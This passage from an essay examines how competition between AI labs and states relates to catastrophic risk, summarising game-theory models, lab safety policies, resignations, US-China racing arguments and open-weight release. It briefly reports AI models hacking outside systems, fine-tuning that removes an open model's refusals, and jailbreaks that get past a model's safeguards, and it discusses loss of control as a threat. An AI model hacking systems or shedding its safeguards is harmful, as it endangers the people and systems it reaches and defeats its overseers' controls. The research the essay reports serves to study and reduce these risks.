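Even with nine oracles in use, the one remaining developer of agents accounts for more than half of the hazard. In the last case, the world is slightly more dangerous than if nobody had switched. A safer but slower product tends to lose customers to rivals, so this could happen if the companies still building agents used the money from those customers to make their agents more capable.

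The developers are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. If one leading company accounted for half of the original hazard of 0.5, its switch alone would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 24 percent, the same as if only the other nine switched.

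## How models of competition link rivalry to catastrophe

A company that adopts a safer but slower design loses more business to its rivals when competition is stronger, meaning that the reward for being ahead is larger. The strength of competition is distinct from the number of competitors. Twenty companies may sell such similar models that a month's lead earns almost nothing, while two governments may each believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the other.

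Researchers study both with game theory, working out what each player would do to serve its own interests, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. The probabilities in these models follow from assumed inputs, so they illustrate how rivalry can cause danger but do not estimate the actual risk.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but as µ shrinks, a reckless team can more easily beat a more skilful one.

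Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, and suppose that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. They choose the same s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth se to it, the difference between its own success and its rival's. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

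se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

Here s is 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and there would be no disaster. But either team could then gain by being slightly less careful, so complete safety is not an equilibrium.

With µ still at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
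|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column, and more teams make it more dangerous. In the first column, for example, a team with four rivals would rarely win anyway, so it has little to lose by taking a risk.

Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. If µ is 5 and e is 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent with two teams but 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and with five teams the most capable one is seldom weak.

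The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because they can react to a close contest. If everyone knows that the leader is ahead by a small margin Δ, the leader will choose a safety level of only Δ/e. At any higher level, the runner-up would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it. With e = 1 and a margin of 0.1, the probability of disaster is 90 percent.

### Speeding up when the danger is shared

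Teams in that model choose once how careful to be, whereas labs in Gan's model choose how fast to go by fixing the share of their computing power that goes to capability research during takeoff. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the remaining computing power serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs, but a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

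If every lab takes a month longer, the industry's cumulative hazard falls by some amount V. If only one of N equal labs does so, the hazard falls by V/N, because that lab accounts for one Nth of it. All the labs become safer, but the lab that slowed down counts only the benefit to itself.

Against this benefit it weighs two costs. Receiving its payoff a month later costs it r, the monthly discount rate. Giving its rivals a month's head start costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab therefore slows down only if

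V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, that is, V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule slows all the labs together, no lab's odds of winning change. The industry's benefit includes the whole reduction in hazard, so a month's delay is worthwhile if V ≥ r.

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a lab acting alone accepts a month's delay only if V is at least 8.3 percent, whereas 0.25 percent is enough under a common rule. A month's delay that lowered cumulative hazard by 0.05 would be worthwhile for the industry, but no single lab would choose it. The contest doesn't have to be winner-take-all for this to happen. In this example, a lab that is a year ahead of two equally placed rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

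| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
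| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75 percent for three labs is an assumption, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would race at the corresponding speed. The other rows show how the probability changes from that starting point. Halving κ while keeping three labs lowers the probability slightly more than removing a lab does, so the strength of competition needs to be considered separately from the number of competitors. The 6 percent depends on labs accepting a takeoff of almost six years.

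In the model, labs race this hard because the contest and the shared danger reinforce each other. Removing only the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. Keeping the contest but making each lab account for all the danger its own research adds lowers it to 33 percent.

If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. A racing lab accepts a month's delay if V is at least 1.7 percent, still about seven times the threshold under a common rule. In this case the shared danger explains more of the gap than the contest does, averaged over the two orders in which Gan can remove them.

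In the model, labs keep racing even when they are required to do more safety research. If every lab has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing labs put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limits speed.

Labs also devote more of their computing power to capability research when takeoff would be faster. If the contest is otherwise unchanged, three labs devote 33 percent when a full-speed takeoff would last 36 months, and 95 percent when it would last 12 months or less. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month of delay adds more exposure to it.

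### Adding more labs

In the table above, Gan divides the same total hazard among all the labs, so adding a fourth lab does not make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. With more labs, each one accounts for less of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from, so the value of V at which it would slow down rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

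Each additional lab might instead bring its own hazard. When Gan holds the hazard per lab fixed, the threshold is about 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Labs may therefore slow down as more rivals join, because a lab with little chance of winning gains less from a month's lead. But there are also more labs that could cause a catastrophe, and in Gan's calculations the total probability of one still rises with each added lab, up to five.

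Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

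The same critical size determines whether giving every firm more resources makes the technology safer. More resources always bring the technology sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also allow enough safety work to reduce the risk, but in a market with many firms they increase it. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many.

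### Restraint by one lab

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace of the common rule while its rivals remain free to choose their own pace, the rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs. If the lab slows only to a 10 percent research share, the probability is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do the same.

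In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how the prize compares with what each lab is worth without it. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less. A voluntary agreement to keep to the common pace would also break down, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about leading by example. According to UChicago Harris, their model implies that if one company can credibly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A rival that expects the company to abandon its commitment has no reason to slow down.

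### Whether greater danger stops the race

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard that can grow with the distance.

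A firm's profits grow at the rate α times its own speed, minus β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and g, the pace of safety relative to racing speed, is one half. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow by 5 percent, 5 points less. A firm that slows to the pace of safety while its rival races has no profit growth, 10 points less than if it had raced too. Let λ be the constant hazard that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing hazard does.

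| Hazard from racing | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| λ between the two limits | 5 to 10% a year | Racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Only pacing |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. The threat that breaking away will start a permanent race can sustain pacing. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by keeping level with safety. Patience also helps, because patient firms give more weight to the higher hazard that comes later in a race.

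These results apply most clearly when the firms start with equal capabilities and safety is level with those capabilities. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader may race forever even in conditions that would otherwise favour pacing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

In the model that Tan (2025) presents in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. Two players each decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence first, at a cost I. It is safe with probability p and then yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. (This V is a sum of value, unlike Gan's.) Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. The payoffs are

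Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The catastrophe term, D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p), no matter how large D is.

For example, let I be 1, p be 0.9 and S be 0. A player deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 1.1. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 12.2. The player therefore deploys at an expected loss when the prize is between 1.1 and 12.2, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". Raising the loss from catastrophe to 1,000 extends the top of this range to 112, but players still deploy once the prize exceeds 1.1.

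A player who believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to go first. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, a player who thinks its own system is two percentage points less likely to cause one will prefer to lead even if the prize is worth nothing.

Tan's result assumes that if one player waits, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too, so greater danger gives the firm a reason to slow down. Tan acknowledges this difference and argues that a model in which players choose restraint before the race begins does not describe a race already under way. The two results therefore differ mainly over whether one player's restraint can still change what the other does, and less over how much players fear catastrophe.

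Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Four outcomes are possible, depending on the cost of losing control, the size of the winner's advantage and the gap between the states:

- both pause because each would rather pause whatever the other does;
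- both race because each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe;
- both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so;
- the leader pauses and the weaker state races, hoping to overtake it.

In the model, pausing serves each state's own interests if losing control of AI would be bad enough, and that threshold is lower when winning the race brings a smaller advantage. States are most tempted to race when they are almost level. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium is possible without altruism, and they see rising public and expert concern as a sign that it is becoming more plausible. The model does not show that governments believe losing control would be bad enough to justify a pause. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

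### What rivals can see

Pacing is harder to sustain when labs can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which a rival cannot see the new model. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. The rival may then race too, but the cheater keeps its lead.

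In the middle range of hazard, where both racing and pacing can last, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. In the low range, pacing cannot last even if labs are fully open about their internal models, and in the high range it can last however long the delay is. Because the leading labs hold stronger models than they release, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that they could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators.

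*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, though possibly later than a monopolist would. If they learn of a stop too slowly, neither gains by stopping first, and both may race forever, which would make disaster certain.

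In this model, a firm may also suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each would rather stop second. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough.

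Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information applies to a different situation, in which teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped and can still respond. A regime that revealed every lab's exact position but gave no way to respond to cheating could have the disadvantages of both.

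### Where the models agree

The most consistent result is that a bigger reward for being ahead makes catastrophe more likely. Armstrong and colleagues model this reward as enmity, Gan as the contest, and Roussel and colleagues as the winner's advantage. In Tan's model, giving the follower half the prize eliminates the incentive to go first.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a larger gain from a firm's own progress favours racing. But if the hazard is constant, a larger loss from the rival's progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because each firm then earns less when both race.

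In the three models that vary the number of competitors, adding more usually increases the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception for skilled teams that know only their own capability. The agreement among the three models is weaker than it looks, because Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab shows a rise only in the cases calculated. The other models have two players, so they don't show whether a third would increase the danger.

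Greater danger encourages restraint in most of the models, with Tan's the clear exception. Even in *Racing to the Precipice*, a worse disaster makes the race safer, because losing to a rival looks less bad by comparison, which lowers e, the enmity between teams.

All these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly, and people may not. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further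 round.

Participants chose unsafe development just as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, but their opponent's last move did. In the fullest statistical analysis of 338 participants, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this effect was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

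The researchers had not planned to test how rivals' moves and race position affect players, so those findings need to be replicated. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. But a private risk should deter a calculating player more than a shared one, and raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent still made no measurable difference. If lab leaders behave like these participants, greater danger may slow them less than Fudenberg and Koh's model implies, and seeing a rival slow down may slow them more.

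## How competing companies and countries have behaved

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. The reasons it published included competition.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. The company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. Protection against a hostile state stealing a model's parameters, for example, is now only a recommendation. The change weakened Anthropic's promises about future models, though Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis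 for the research organisation GovAI, that the company kept all its existing safeguards.

Anthropic mainly argues that risk depends on the whole industry. In its view, if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But the July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company withdrew the promise because it expected a pause to weaken its position, before any pause had done so.

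Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. RAND, a research organisation, considered its own highest standard of security for model parameters "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would have faced some of the same difficulties.

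The old promise was also weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund thought even before the change that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

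The July version still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, the situation in which the models of racing predict the most danger. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to it.

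### Clauses about rivals at other labs

Other companies also tie their safeguards to what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six frameworks, including OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

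OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. It must also stay more protective than the other developer, a condition meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

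A lab that loosens its safeguards can remain more protective than a rival and still allow much more harm. Suppose a lab receives 1,000 dangerous requests a day and blocks 95 percent of them, while a small rival receives ten and blocks 60 percent. Fifty requests get through at the lab and four at the rival. If the lab cut its blocking rate to 61 percent, it would still be stricter than the rival, but 390 requests would get through. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out if the company judges that risk correctly.

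The harm from lowering a safety standard depends on the type of danger. A determined weapon-maker can switch to a model with weaker safeguards, so a stricter lab may achieve little by holding out alone. But accidents such as harmful health advice increase with the number of people using a model. Williams and colleagues also warn that a lab can misjudge how capable a rival's model is or how well the rival protects it. Several companies could then each accept small increases in risk that add up to a large one.

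Google DeepMind, by contrast, made its policy less permissive in September 2025. It removed a line, written that February, saying that adopting its safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations did the same. It can still relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection. The existence of all these permissions does not show that any company has used them.

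### Resignations and warnings

In autumn 2026 several insiders said that the labs were not being careful enough. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). Yoshua Bengio then urged staff who care about safety to leave the frontier labs.

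In an investigation, the *New York Times* alleged that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu's (2026) summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Two departures cannot show how common these views are, because satisfied employees don't resign in protest. Axios reported in November that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, which is some evidence that the views are not rare. But a broken culture or an ignored warning may have causes other than competition. Executives with no rivals might dismiss a warning because they are overconfident or because acting on it would be expensive.

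### Restraint under the same competition

Labs have also accepted delay and scrutiny while competing just as hard. Amodei publicly argued for pacing, and Anthropic later postponed a training run. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

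Anthropic and OpenAI have both let in outside evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness makes pacing easier to sustain. Outside access could provide that openness, but the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show how much companies can still withhold.

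The broadest commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and prevent it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
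- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says that legislation might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal requirement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start".

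These terms don't limit speed, so a company could satisfy every layer while developing AI as fast as it can. In Gan's model, compulsory safety research lowers the risk much less if labs remain free to race. An audit can still catch an individual dangerous model, and a shared standard reduces the advantage of skipping tests. But all six companies are American, so the accord doesn't constrain Chinese developers.

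### Whether competition caused any of this

Measuring the effect of competition would require knowing what the same companies would have done without rivals, which no one can observe. The record shows how labs behave under competition, but not how likely catastrophe would be without it.

Anthropic had rivals both when it made its promise in 2023 and when it withdrew that promise in 2026, so the mere existence of competition cannot explain the withdrawal. Competition may have grown fiercer, but models had also come closer to the danger thresholds and politics had shifted. Competition can also spread precautions. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic had hoped for this and called it a "race to the top".

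A company's own explanation is more direct evidence than timing, but it also suits the company, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting to wanting the revenue. Anthropic has promised to delay if it has a clear lead, which could help test its explanation. If it gained such a lead and did not delay, competition would look more like an excuse than the reason for its actions.

### The argument for racing

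Governments justify haste in a similar way. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that a state should develop AI with speed as its main aim, to finish before its competitors.

The argument needs three premises. China would lead if the United States did not race, its lead would be decisive, and its victory would be worse than the danger that racing adds. Let q be the probability of a catastrophe such as loss of control, and w the probability that China gains lasting dominance if there is no catastrophe. Let d be how bad that dominance would be, where 1 means as bad as the catastrophe. The expected loss is

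q + (1 − q) × w × d

Racing raises q but is supposed to lower w. In the following illustration, racing doubles q from 10 to 20 percent.

| Case | w without racing | w with racing | Racing is better only if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China would race anyway, and a lead is usually decisive | 60% | 30% | 0.33 |
| A lead is decisive half as often | 30% | 15% | 0.67 |
| China races only if the United States does | 30% | 30% | 3.3 |

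In the first case, racing makes sense for anyone who considers Chinese dominance at least a third as bad as the catastrophe, while in the last it makes sense only for someone who considers it more than three times as bad. Two people who fear a Chinese victory equally can therefore disagree about racing because they have different expectations of how China will react.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find that China's public statements and conduct do not yet suggest a plan to race to superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has even loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance almost entirely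 to "US-associated actors". They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in promoting that story.

This evidence is mostly public, and a government with a secret programme would try to look much like one without. China could also take the lead without aiming for superintelligence if the United States stopped for long enough, which Lifland and colleagues estimate to be about a year.

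Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also challenge the claim that racing is best whatever a rival does. In the usual model, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each does better by racing. But these payoffs leave out the danger that racing creates for the winner. If that danger reduces the 4 to 2.5 and each 2 to 1, a side does better by holding back if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races. They accept that racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think cooperation or carefully designed deterrence could change what the rival does.

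The second premise is hard to test in advance. Superintelligence might neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines or building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this, and others expect spies to erase any lead. If the sceptics are right, it matters less who wins the race.

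### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues raise three dangers against the third premise. One is that the United States could lose. At most one country can win, and starting a race might push China into an effort it would not otherwise make.

A race could also lead to war. It would speed up military AI and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which could tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate the decision to launch. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A state that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might also attack before it was too late. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. They reply that the United States risked nuclear war in the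 Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

They consider loss of control a potentially far worse danger. A race leaves less time for safety research, draws money and people away from it and makes states less willing to share results. A single careless developer could then determine the outcome for everyone. Even someone who cares only about the United States therefore has less reason to favor racing, because an American AI that escaped control would threaten Americans too.

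### Keeping a lead in order to spend it

The best argument for staying ahead is that a lead gives a country time it can later use for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country only a week ahead would not have time for this. *Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this reasoning, because the leading team in its model takes fewer risks when it is further ahead.

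Rendall and colleagues question whether events would follow this plan. China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, or refuse the terms afterwards. An American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. The plan also depends on a government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

These objections are strongest against sprinting to build a lead. The United States already has a lead, and could protect it by guarding its models against theft while slowing down for a few months. The main question about that policy is whether a leader would actually use its lead to slow down, since being ahead adds no safety if the leader refuses to give up any of its advantage.

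### An agreement between the United States and China

In July 2026, Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a US-China agreement instead of a race. Rendall and colleagues list it among calls for international restrictions on superintelligence or a worldwide moratorium on frontier development. If both countries kept to such limits, neither would have to choose between racing and falling behind.

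Each side in an agreement would need to know that the other was complying. Rendall and colleagues think states might not accept the monitoring this requires, and similar obstacles have long hampered plans for international control of atomic energy. Limits on computing power would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If the agreement collapsed, the result could be the fast takeoff that Lifland and colleagues fear.

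Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if a treaty fails, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A working alignment method could be worth sharing for the same reason, though a country in a close race might not use it if doing so took several months.

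## Open and closed release and the risk of misuse

Even if an agreement between the United States and China limited what companies build next, it could not take back models they have already published. Open release also affects racing, safety research and the balance of power, but the longest-running argument against it is that it helps people who want to cause mass death.

### Degrees of openness

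Training a model adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has them has the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers. It may limit use to its staff, admit a few trusted partners, or sell access to everyone through a website or programming interface. Users send requests and receive answers without getting the weights.

Users can download the weights of an open-weight model. A developer can also publish its training code and data, so that others with enough computing power can repeat the training. A lab that keeps its models closed can still spread capabilities by publishing research, since a paper that describes a cheaper way to train models helps other developers.

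In practice, "open" usually means only that the weights are public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed as much about its training data as the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. For misuse, the weights matter most, because anyone who downloads them gets a trained model for free. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) put the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million.

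### Why a release cannot be undone

A company that runs a model as a service can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users, fix weaknesses as they are found and withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Websites that host the weights can stop new downloads, but people who already have the files can keep sharing them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but by early March copies were spreading over peer-to-peer networks.

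Once a model's weights are downloaded, the only safeguards that remain are those trained into the model, mainly a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. More training can remove that tendency. OpenAI's researchers did this to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model the company released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero and that the model could stay just as capable.

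In 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that is unusually good at hacking. It said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

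In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Even good screening and monitoring would protect only Z.ai's own service, since people who run the weights themselves can leave those systems out.

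### The misuse argument

The argument that open release raises existential risk through misuse assumes that the model gives real help towards mass harm, that this help exceeds what people could get elsewhere, that someone would use it for that purpose, and that defences would not keep up. If any of these assumptions is false, the release adds little risk of this kind.

To see how the premises combine, let n be the number of groups that attempt a mass-casualty attack each year, s the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody stopped it, and d the share of those successes that defences prevent. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

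A = n × s × (1 − d)

The numbers in this table are only for illustration.

| Case | n | s | d | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 100 | 0.10% | 90% | 0.010 |
| The model makes success 1.4 times as likely | 100 | 0.14% | 90% | 0.014 |
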